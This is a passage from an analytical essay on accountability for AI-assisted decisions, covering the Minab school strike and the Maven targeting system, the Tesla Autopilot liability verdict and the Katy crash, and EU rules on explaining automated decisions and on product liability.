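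The Pentagon has not published its full review. In July, more than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) noted that there was still no final accounting. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported that investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike. By September, officials described the report as nearly complete. In mid-October, the department still called the investigation ongoing, and advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon decides when the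 report is complete and so could delay the deadline.

The only published official finding is from a United Nations fact-finding mission. In September it found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that this went beyond negligence. Its report is not binding, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump said in July that he doubted anybody would ever be able to say what happened. His own officials had already established a good deal about the strike, so for those parts, at least, the obstacle to a public account was secrecy.

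### Two accounts of who was to blame

On 18 March Albergotti reported in Semafor that people, not AI, were to blame. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told him that human analysts had failed to recognise subtle changes in satellite images, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the target database. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can process far more information, and that even an internet search might have revealed the school.

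Bloomberg's account in September emphasized AI's role more. According to the officials cited in the Los Angeles Times, some Centcom staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It was unclear why. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify the target. A person familiar with the work said the function had already caught some anomalies.

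Both accounts start with an outdated record, so they conflict less than they seem to. Albergotti describes Maven's vision models as mostly helping with unknown or moving targets. Fixed sites came from a list that the military had built up over decades, and human reviewers would normally look at a site again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they noticed something odd, they could ask for a computer comparison of old and new images. The two accounts may also be compatible on why the mistake wasn't caught. If staff thought the software made such checks automatically, they would have had little reason to ask for one. In that case, people made the original mistake, and misplaced trust in the software, which is closely related to automation bias, led staff to miss a chance to correct it.

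This reading is an inference, since neither account establishes that anyone who handled the Minab site held that belief. Bloomberg's sources were closer to the inquiry and spoke six months later, so their account of what Centcom's staff did deserves more weight. Albergotti's argument that AI could have found the school is plausible, and Palantir's later function supports it, but in February nobody had built or requested such a check.

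### A stale record, fast work or an opaque model

The outdated record is the best-supported explanation for the strike. Military experts told Albergotti that staff would have removed the site from the target list if they had identified it as a school. The strike had at least two causes. The record was wrong, and nobody checked it against current evidence. Correcting the record or making that check would have prevented the strike. The order to attack quickly, the cuts to the civilian-harm team and the reliance on Maven are all possible reasons why nobody checked.

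Speed may explain why the last reviews failed, but not why the entry remained wrong for years after an analyst had noticed the changes. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months. In this war, he said, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. If that person worked 80 hours over those two weeks, they spent an average of 2.4 minutes on each target. Sankar was promoting his product, and other people also reviewed the targets, but 2.4 minutes is not enough to look for signs that an entry is out of date.

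Commanders could have made time for a basic check by assigning more people. If opening a recent satellite image and searching the web takes ten minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour day for 21 people. Some sites would take much longer, and many would have no presence online. Even so, the lack of checking seems to have been partly a decision about staff and priorities. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a September hearing in Washington warned of the same general problem.

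There is no public evidence that an opaque model caused the error. The site was on the list because a database classified it as a military facility, a reason any reviewer could understand and check. A ranking model might have moved the site up the list for reasons nobody could reconstruct, but the site's label would still have been wrong. Users may also have been unable to see when the supporting image was taken or when the entry was last reviewed. That would be a fault in the display, which its designers could fix by showing both dates.

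The military may hold records that could confirm or overturn this assessment.

| Record | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| Edit history of the site's database entry | Who last reviewed the site, when, and with which image |
| Maven's event log | Whether the software suggested the site or only displayed it, and how it ranked it |
| Stored outputs of vision models | Whether any model compared old and new images, and whether it detected a change |
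| Users' activity logs | How long each reviewer spent on the site and which sources they opened |
| Requests for target vetting | Whether Centcom asked for the optional check |
| Training material and contracts | Whether anyone had told staff that Maven would flag old data |

Some results would change the assessment. If a vision model had compared the images and found no change, its error would be part of the cause, and investigators would need to rerun it to find out why it failed. If the activity logs showed that reviewers had spent an hour on the site, time pressure would explain much less. Investigators could also add the analyst's 2019 note to a copy of the system and prepare the list again. If the system still recommended the site as a target, better data alone would not have prevented the strike.

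### Maven in Somalia and Syria

Maven may also have contributed to civilian deaths in strikes before the one in Minab. In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published an investigation by Namir Shabibi into the system's early use. Citing Manson's book, Shabibi writes that Maven's models arrived in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. He reports that civilian harm in Somalia increased afterwards. The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), says there is no evidence for advocates' claims that the models reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

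The number of strikes that used Maven is still classified, so outsiders can compare the periods before and after it arrived, but not strikes with and without it. Much else changed in Somalia at about the same time. In March 2017, months before Maven arrived, President Trump declared parts of the country an area of active hostilities, which loosened the rules for strikes. According to *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* in The Nation, the United States carried out 48 strikes there during Barack Obama's eight years in office (6 a year) and 219 during Trump's first four (about 55 a year).

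Suppose, as an invented example, that strikes killed an average of 0.5 civilians each before Maven and 0.3 afterwards. If the number of strikes rose from 6 to 55 a year, annual civilian deaths would rise more than fivefold, from 3 to 16.5, even though each strike killed fewer civilians on average.

The rules for strikes could also have changed the number of deaths per strike. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an analysis by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism of 884 air operations. The analysis linked the civilian toll to the rules on authorising strikes and on how much civilian harm commanders may accept.

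Given these changes, the increase does not show that Maven caused more harm. However, simply adjusting for the number of strikes could hide a real effect, because the project was meant to speed up targeting and may have made some of the additional strikes possible. Even so, no public evidence shows a reduction in harm. Only the Pentagon has the data to test Maven's effect on harm, which it could do by comparing strikes with and without Maven that followed the same rules.

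A strike in Syria shows a different kind of error from the one in Minab. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. Shabibi reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The attack killed two men and severed the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

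If Barakat's account is right, the perception model correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was to treat it as a threat. An explanation of how the model recognised vehicles would not have helped the commander, who needed to know who was inside the vehicle.

### Can trained judgment make up for opacity?

Wood and Rebera think people can use opaque systems responsibly without understanding how they work. They accept that requiring a human to approve each step is not enough, because that person may not understand the system, may be too slow to intervene, or may defer to the machine. They propose training operators' practical judgment, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for when no rule covers it. A second machine could monitor the first without getting tired, but they argue that it would miss some of what matters morally, because nobody can write all of it down in advance.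 For example, a targeting system might correctly identify an enemy soldier but miss a reason not to shoot. They think operators need good character, well-trained intuition and a basic knowledge of what the system does.

In their example, an opaque system flags an unarmed person as a threat. The operator watches the video, sees no weapon, and does nothing. The operator can judge correctly without any explanation of the model because the video is separate evidence that contradicts the flag. In Minab, reviewers who saw only the old classification and old images would have had no reason to be suspicious, however good their intuition was.

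The analyst who noticed the changes at the site in 2019 showed good judgment, which supports Wood and Rebera's claim that people can spot what a system misses. But the observation had no effect because it stayed in a tool that the people choosing targets did not use, a problem that training better analysts would not have solved.

Wood and Rebera also suggest treating judgment as a limited resource, which applies well to a list of 1,000 targets. If a commander can consider only 50 difficult cases carefully, they should choose the sites where a mistake would be worst, such as those near homes or with old entries. But someone has to know which sites those are, and the Minab entry probably looked routine, since confidence in it was high.

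The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that people can trust expert intuition only when the environment contains regular patterns and the expert has had the chance to learn them through practice and feedback. CW-Net's safety driver had that chance on the test track, since he saw within seconds whether the car stopped. A nurse often learns within days whether a patient had sepsis. An officer who approves a target may see that the missile hit the intended building and count the strike as a success, without ever learning who was inside.

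Figures from Somalia suggest that feedback on targeting errors can be rare. US Africa Command acknowledges six civilian deaths there, while Airwars has recorded 103 incidents that may have killed up to 170 civilians, according to Guardian reporting cited in Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟* ("What happened in Jamame?"). Six is about 3.5% of 170. If an officer approves 1,000 targets, 10 of them wrong, and has a 3.5% chance of hearing about each error, there is a 70% chance that she will never hear about any of them. This is a rough estimate, because 170 is an upper estimate and the military may discuss errors internally that it does not acknowledge in public. But such an officer could easily become more confident with every strike without getting better at spotting mistakes.

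Late feedback causes similar problems. Centcom's staff may have learned within hours that they had hit a school, but the inquiry took months to work out why. US forces had struck 11,000 targets by the end of March, according to the Trump administration. Staff chose most of those targets before they could learn from the finding about Maven.

The military could give officers faster feedback in training. Instructors could add former bases that are now schools or clinics to a practice list, have officers review it at the speed of a real operation, and tell them the same day which ones they missed. Wood and Rebera stress that many of the qualities they value cannot be measured, which may be true of compassion or restraint. But it is easy to measure the share of these schools and clinics that an officer catches, and a command that relies on officers' judgment should know that share before the next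 war.

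## The jury verdict against Tesla over an Autopilot crash

A company sued in a US court usually has to hand over relevant documents, and its staff have to answer questions under oath, whereas the Pentagon can keep its records of the Minab strike secret. In August 2025, after four years of litigation, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot software and awarded about $243 million in damages against the company.

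The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) gives a detailed public account of the evidence. In it, Judge Beth Bloom decided which claims and experts a jury should hear. At this stage, a judge reads disputed evidence in favour of the side that wants a trial and asks whether a reasonable jury could agree with that side, but does not decide who is right.

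### The crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, that ends at a T-junction. He had switched on Autopilot, which combined cruise control that adjusts to traffic with a lane-keeping feature called Autosteer. The cruise control was limited to 45 miles an hour on this kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 while Autosteer kept steering.

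He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He later accepted that it was his job to watch the road, and that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet (300 metres) away. But he also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a copilot that would avoid crashes.

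### What the car recorded and what the parties disputed

The plaintiffs' experts used the car's log and an augmented video, which showed what the software had detected. In discussing their testimony, Bloom does not describe how these records were retrieved from the car.

The software had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but the car gave no collision warning and did not brake. Just over a minute before the crash, the display had shown McGee a message that the cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator. Autopilot switched off 1.65 seconds before impact, with another visual alert but no explanation.

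A rough calculation suggests that a warning could have helped. At one point the video showed the stop sign 61 metres ahead. One of Tesla's experts reconstructed the junction and placed the Tahoe about 42 metres beyond the sign, so the car was then about 103 metres from the Tahoe, or 3.7 seconds away at 62 miles an hour. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car would have needed about 55 metres to stop. A driver warned at that moment would therefore have had about 1.7 seconds to react. This fits the opinion of Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, that a warning or braking could have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

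The log also covered McGee's earlier driving. Autopilot switched off for the rest of a drive after warning an inattentive driver three times, which Tesla called a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot, within 2.5 minutes on average. On the day of the crash, he already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another.

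The two sides agreed on many of the readings but disagreed about what they meant. Both accepted that McGee had never pressed the accelerator more than 20% of the way down, and that Autopilot stayed engaged at that level. Tesla argued that he had still overridden the functions that could have braked the car. The plaintiffs said those functions should have worked anyway.

The two sides also disagreed about the steering wheel sensor. Tesla's system measured attention by the force of the driver's hands on the wheel, and it had detected McGee's hands during the last 20 seconds. Tesla argued that any delay in its hands-off warnings was therefore irrelevant. The plaintiffs replied that McGee was distracted even with a hand on the wheel, and that the sensor was therefore a poor measure of attention.

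### Which claims needed an account of the model's reasoning

The plaintiffs, Angulo and the estate of Benavides Leon, made four claims. Bloom dismissed two, defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. According to the defence law firm WSHB, the misrepresentation claim failed because Tesla owed the plaintiffs no direct duty. The claims of defective design and failure to warn went to the jury.

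Florida has two tests for defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it as intended or in a way the maker could foresee. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting that design made the product unreasonably dangerous. Plaintiffs can win under the consumer-expectation test alone.

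| Claim | Main evidence | Did it require an account of the model's reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Design: Autopilot worked on roads it was not meant for | Owner's manual, the car's location data, rival systems | No |
| Design: Tesla monitored drivers poorly | Strikeouts, federal investigations, rival systems | No |
| Design: the car detected obstacles but did not warn or brake | Log, augmented video, Tesla's public statements | Not under the consumer-expectation test |
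| Failure to warn | Manual, on-screen messages, McGee's testimony | No |

The first design claim depended on Tesla's open decision to let drivers use Autosteer on roads like Card Sound Road, even though its manual said the feature was only for highways and limited-access roads. The car could tell what class of road it was on, and General Motors already limited its system to suitable roads. Tesla replied that General Motors' system needed stricter limits because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel, and that under industry guidance, drivers decide when to use a system like Autopilot. Bloom was not persuaded that this settled the matter, partly because Tesla already blocked Autosteer when the seat belt was unfastened or a door was open.

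For the second claim, Moore argued that a one-week suspension after each strikeout would have prevented the crash. Tesla objected that McGee would have had fewer strikeouts under such a rule, so nobody could say that Autopilot would have been off that day. This is true, but fewer strikeouts would have meant that he was driving more attentively. Bloom also noted that Tesla had since introduced such a suspension.

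The third claim dealt most directly with how the software worked. Mary Cummings, an expert on autonomous systems who testified for the plaintiffs, could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency braking or the braking had failed independently. The plaintiffs themselves called the relationship between the systems opaque because complex algorithms controlled it. Tesla argued that Cummings's opinion was unreliable because she did not know which had happened. Bloom ruled that she did not need to explain the failure, because an expert could use the car's behaviour and Tesla's advertising to show that the car had not done what a reasonable consumer would expect.

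Opacity would have mattered more if Florida required plaintiffs to propose a safer design. To show how Tesla should have changed the braking software, the plaintiffs would have needed to know why it did not respond to the Tahoe. Moore could only list likely reasons, such as the Tahoe's angle, poor lighting and the car's speed. Tesla said the warning and braking systems were designed for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a parked one. Its expert tested 2019 models from Mercedes-Benz, Subaru and Volvo to support the argument that no car of that year would have prevented the crash. Even under such a rule, the plaintiffs could have proposed blocking Autopilot on unsuitable roads. European law deals with the difficulty of explaining complex products partly through presumptions of defect.

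The failure-to-warn claim depended on what drivers understood. A manufacturer has no duty to warn of an obvious danger, and Tesla argued that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking at the road. Bloom asked instead whether it was obvious that drivers could not rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision. She cited the product's name, statements by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, and a survey done for Tesla in Germany, in which 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself.

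Tesla also said that McGee had not read the manual. That would normally defeat the claim, because a better warning doesn't help someone who doesn't read it. But a claim can survive if the maker's own fault keeps people from reading the warning. Stempel (2025) reported for Reuters that this claim survived partly because the risks might be hard to find in a manual on the car's touchscreen.

### How 33% of the fault became $243 million

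Under Florida law an injury can have several legal causes, each of which must be a substantial factor but need not be the only or main cause. McGee's carelessness therefore did not clear Tesla if Tesla's design had also contributed and his behaviour was foreseeable. McGee was not a defendant in this trial. The plaintiffs had sued him separately and settled, according to Fortune (2025).

The electric-vehicle news site Electrek reports an award of $43 million in compensatory damages for the plaintiffs' losses and $200 million in punitive damages. 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese summary of Electrek's reporting, gives the percentages and adds that the punitive damages were against Tesla alone. If the $43 million is Tesla's 33% share, the full losses would be about $130 million.

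| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages for all losses | $43 million ÷ 0.33 | About $130 million |
| Share of the fault not assigned to Tesla | 67% of $130 million | About $87 million |
| Tesla's compensatory damages | 33% of $130 million | $43 million |
| Punitive damages | Not divided by fault | $200 million |
| Tesla's total | $43 million + $200 million | $243 million |

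Florida generally makes each wrongdoer pay only its own share of compensatory damages. Some other states let an injured person collect all of these damages from one wrongdoer, who must then try to recover the others' shares from them. Under such a rule, Tesla could have owed the full $130 million, plus the punitive damages.

The percentage of fault had a fairly small effect on the total. If the jury had blamed Tesla for only 10%, its compensatory damages would have been $13 million and its total $213 million. US juries don't have to give reasons for their percentages, so the public cannot learn from the verdict why this jury chose 33%.

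Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

### The appeal

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In the latest reported step, on 9 November 2026, it urged the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect in the car (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending at that time.

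Business groups support Tesla. One led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that the verdict could hold back innovative products (Kang, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*, 2026). An association of manufacturers objects to punishing carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*, 2026).

The plaintiffs say the jury heard enough evidence to find that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects had led to the crash (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers says liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, 2026).

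Tesla's argument about recklessness has some merit. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without it. But the jury already assigned Tesla less than half of the fault, and Tesla could easily have foreseen McGee's misuse from its own records. The argument about innovation is weak against the first two design claims, since location limits and better monitoring were available in 2019 and would not have stopped Tesla from developing Autopilot. It is stronger against the third, because a large award could punish a company for failing to do something that perhaps no car could do at the time.

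The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. The effect of the limit depends on which compensatory figure the court uses. A limit of three times Tesla's share would be $129 million, which would reduce the company's total to $172 million. A limit of three times the estimated full losses would be $390 million, and the existing punitive award would be within it.

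### The crash in Katy, Texas

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove through a T-junction in Katy, near Houston, and into a house, killing Martha Avila, who was 76. The driver told police that the car's automated driving system was on. The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) reports that he had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a newer Tesla system that also requires the driver to supervise it, but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was going faster than 70 miles an hour where the limit was 30.

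| | Key Largo, 2019 | Katy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Never more than 20% | 100% |
| Driver-assistance system | Still steering; the parties dispute whether it could brake | Engaged, then overridden |
| Driver's account | Was reaching for his phone | Had passed out |
| Tesla's legal responsibility | 33% of the fault, under appeal | Undecided |

The log is strong evidence that the software did not accelerate the car by itself, but it does not show why the driver pressed the pedal. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* reports that nobody applied the brake in the final minutes and that the driver said he had passed out. The log could look the same whether he pressed the pedal unintentionally after fainting, mistook it for the brake, or pressed it deliberately. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas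 home* reports that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". These may be relevant to his attitude to the software, but they cannot show what happened that evening.

The difference matters for the criminal case, because prosecutors have charged him with manslaughter, and for establishing the cause of the crash. The NTSB has not yet determined that cause, so The Next Web's summary that it blamed the driver and not the software overstates the agency's findings.

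Tesla had published similar data within four days of the crash, and Covering Katy News' *NTSB Confirms Tesla Driver Overrode Full Self-Driving Before Fatal Katy-Area Crash* describes the NTSB's findings as independent confirmation. The NTSB examined the evidence itself, and a security camera recorded the car's path, but the pedal reading comes from a system designed by Tesla, which is a party to the investigation. Physical evidence can provide a further check. After an earlier Tesla crash in Texas, the NTSB used the car's data recorder and damage to the steering wheel to establish that someone had been in the driver's seat.

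A log also cannot show whether the car should have responded fully to the pedal. Drivers sometimes need full power to escape danger, so a system that withholds it could cause other crashes. But a car that can detect a residential street and the end of a road might reasonably limit its acceleration there. Avila's family has sued both the driver and Tesla for negligence. The reading of 100% supports Tesla's defence that the driver caused the crash, but the family could also use it to argue that Tesla should have built in such a limit.

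## European law on explaining automated decisions and proving defects

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had rated her credit as too poor. Her dispute led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union in case C-203/22 on what people can learn about such decisions. The woman, whom the judgment calls CK, wanted an explanation of how the assessment had reached its conclusion. In the Tesla case, nobody had to explain how the car's software reached its conclusions, because Judge Bloom let a jury assess the car by what it did.

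### A score that contradicted the refusal

Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit assessments, had calculated CK's score. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to give her meaningful information about its method, but the company went to court and claimed a trade secret. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the company. It had told CK her score and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, but this did not explain how it had arrived at the score.

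The score was also puzzling because it showed very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had treated CK as unable to pay €10 a month.

When CK tried to enforce the decision, Vienna's city council refused, saying the company had already told her enough. She then went to Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert. The expert thought the company should disclose the personal data it had used, the formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also thought the company should list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the company had to disclose under EU law.

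The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people, with some exceptions, from significant decisions based solely on automated processing. A company may make such a decision if a contract requires it or the person has consented, but the person can then ask for human intervention and contest the result. People can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions.

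An earlier ruling had settled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that this depends on whether another company draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to sign a contract. Without that ruling, the phone operator could have said that it did not know how the score was calculated, and the credit agency could have said that it had not made a decision.

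### Why a formula is not enough

The Court of Justice held that CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, because the right is meant to let people contest decisions effectively, and they cannot do so without understanding the reasons. The company must give this explanation in a concise and intelligible form, even if the calculation is complex.

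Sending CK only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet this standard. As with the small pedestrian network described earlier, she might be able to check all the arithmetic and still find no reason for the decision that she could dispute.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. Suppose a lender approves applicants who score at least 600. An applicant scores 571, and the lender reruns its model, changing one entry at a time.

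| Entry changed | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 571 | Refused |
| No late payment last year | 612 | Approved |
| 24 months at the current address instead of 14 | 603 | Approved |
| Annual income of €30,000 instead of €24,000 | 590 | Refused |

The applicant can use this information without understanding the model. If the late payment was someone else's, she can have the record corrected. If it was hers, she can still argue that ten more months at one address have little to do with whether she will repay a loan. She also knows that an income of €30,000 would not have been enough.

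### Could a post-hoc explanation meet the standard?

The judgment does not discuss neural networks or specific explanation methods. But it requires an explanation of what the company "actually applied", which is close to requiring that the explanation be faithful, and this would be hard to meet with some post-hoc methods. If the lender used a local surrogate such as LIME, and the surrogate differed from the actual model for this applicant, the lender would be explaining a procedure it had not used to make the decision.

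SHAP values come from runs of the lender's own model, but an applicant cannot learn from a line such as "income: −12 points" whether an income of €30,000 would have been enough. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for sufficiently flexible models, one cannot rely on such values to answer this kind of question.

Rerunning the actual model avoids this problem, because each row of the table shows the model's output for the changed entry. A lender could therefore probably meet the standard with an opaque model, as long as the inputs mean something to people, as credit records usually do and the pixels of an image do not.

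A table of reruns may also leave out the "principles" the Court mentioned. It shows that ten more months at an address would have changed the result, but not why the lender considers the address at all. The lender can explain that choice even if it cannot explain the model's weights.

Choosing which rows to include in the table gives the lender another way to mislead. It could list the late payment but omit the address to avoid having to defend using it. The applicant cannot check the table without access to the model, and CK had good reason to distrust what Dun & Bradstreet told her. The Court held that if the company's actual assessment differed from the result it gave her, it must explain how it reached the actual assessment.

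*Explain Yourself* (Evans, Nance and colleagues, 2025) describes explainability as both a legal requirement and a scientific challenge. The judgment supports this view for decisions like CK's, but it requires the company to explain the decision to the affected person, not to use a model whose every step she can follow. A company that can't find out how its model treats her data can't use the model's complexity as an excuse for not explaining. This gives companies a legal reason to prefer interpretable models, in addition to Rudin's reasons.

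### Who gets to see a trade secret

The Court of Justice held that a company claiming a trade secret, as Dun & Bradstreet did, must give the information it wants to protect to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores that the Vienna expert wanted.

Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The Court rejected this rule because EU law requires authorities and courts to weigh the interests in each case, and a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance. Secrecy may limit an explanation but should not lead to refusing all information.

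This arrangement resembles de Laat's proposal for oversight bodies. It removes secrecy but not the opacity that comes from how networks learn. An official could still rerun the model to check whether the company's explanation was true. That would solve the applicant's problem with the table, if the authority has the staff and the exact version of the model.

The process can be slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian decision in CK's favour and the Court's judgment, and the Vienna court still had to apply that judgment to her case. The rules may also change, because the European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR. These were still being negotiated when White & Case published *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* in 2026.

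### Logs, oversight and explanations under the AI Act

The GDPR gave CK a right she could use after the refusal. The EU's AI Act also sets requirements for how companies design and operate high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including credit scoring, hiring and law enforcement. An AI system can also be high-risk if it is a product covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, which uses it.

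| Article | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 12 | The system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime |
| 13 | The provider makes the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and tells them its purpose, accuracy, limits and known risks |
| 14 | The provider designs the system so that people can oversee it, understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it |
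| 86 | The deployer explains, on request, the system's role in a decision that significantly affects someone, and the main elements of that decision |

Article 12 requires a log of events, like the one in Tempe, but does not require a record of the reasons for a decision. Article 14 addresses the danger of automation bias, but Jabbour's trial suggests that telling people about a model's faults may not prevent that bias.

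Article 86 covers some decisions that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may miss. If a loan officer uses a score but makes the decision herself, the bank can argue that the decision was not solely automated. Article 86 can still apply, because it covers decisions that people make on the basis of a system's output. However, the bank might satisfy it without explaining why the applicant scored 571. It might only have to explain the score's role, by saying that the cut-off was 600 and the officer saw no reason to make an exception.

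The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed many of the AI Act's duties. Its preamble cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, Articles 12 to 14 will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in products covered by Annex I from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The omnibus did not change the wording of these three articles or Article 86.

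The start date for Article 86 is less clear. The amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, does not postpone it, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk don't apply to Annex III until December 2027. A bank could argue that it has no high-risk system until then. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring, and that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to.

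Under the AI Omnibus, the Act applies to high-risk systems on the market before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private lender that keeps its 2026 model might therefore never have to give an explanation under Article 86. It is unclear whether retraining a model on new data, as lenders often do, would count as a significant change in design.

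Other systems are largely exempt from these duties. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to AI in products covered by Section B of Annex I, which includes the law on approving new types of car, and Articles 12 to 14 are not among them. Vehicle law has its own rules on data recorders. The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it would not help anyone investigate a strike like the one in Minab.

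### What the new Product Liability Directive changes

Someone injured by a faulty perception model needs compensation, and may need an explanation only to get it. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, covers such claims. The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

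The directive treats software as a product, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside any commercial activity. Carmakers are liable for defective software they build into their cars, and the injured person can also sue the company that supplied the software.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use and how it may change if it continues to learn. If the product is meant to prevent damage, as automatic emergency braking is, they must also consider any failure to prevent it. A product is not defective just because a better one exists.

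The directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. It originally covered only those placed after 9 December, and the old directive covered only those placed before 9 December, so neither would have covered a product launched on that day. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap, but the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* still gives 9 December.

### An invented crash, step by step

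Suppose a carmaker puts a self-driving car on the market in 2027. As the car drives through a town at 43 kilometres an hour, a man pulling a tall suitcase starts to cross the road. The perception model labels him as street furniture, so the planning software treats him as stationary, and the car hits him and breaks his hip.

The man first asks the court to order disclosure. He has to present enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible, and a shop's security video of the car failing to slow down on a clear street would probably suffice. The carmaker then has to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, such as the event log, sensor recordings and test results. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate. It can restrict access to trade secrets and require the carmaker to present the evidence in an understandable way, rather than as millions of raw sensor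 readings.

The log shows that the model detected an object 40 metres ahead and gave it the wrong label. The man's expert reruns the model on 100 slightly altered versions of the scene, each with and without the suitcase. The model recognises a person in 12 of the versions with the suitcase and in 96 without it. This is strong evidence that the suitcase affected the result, though the expert can't say why.

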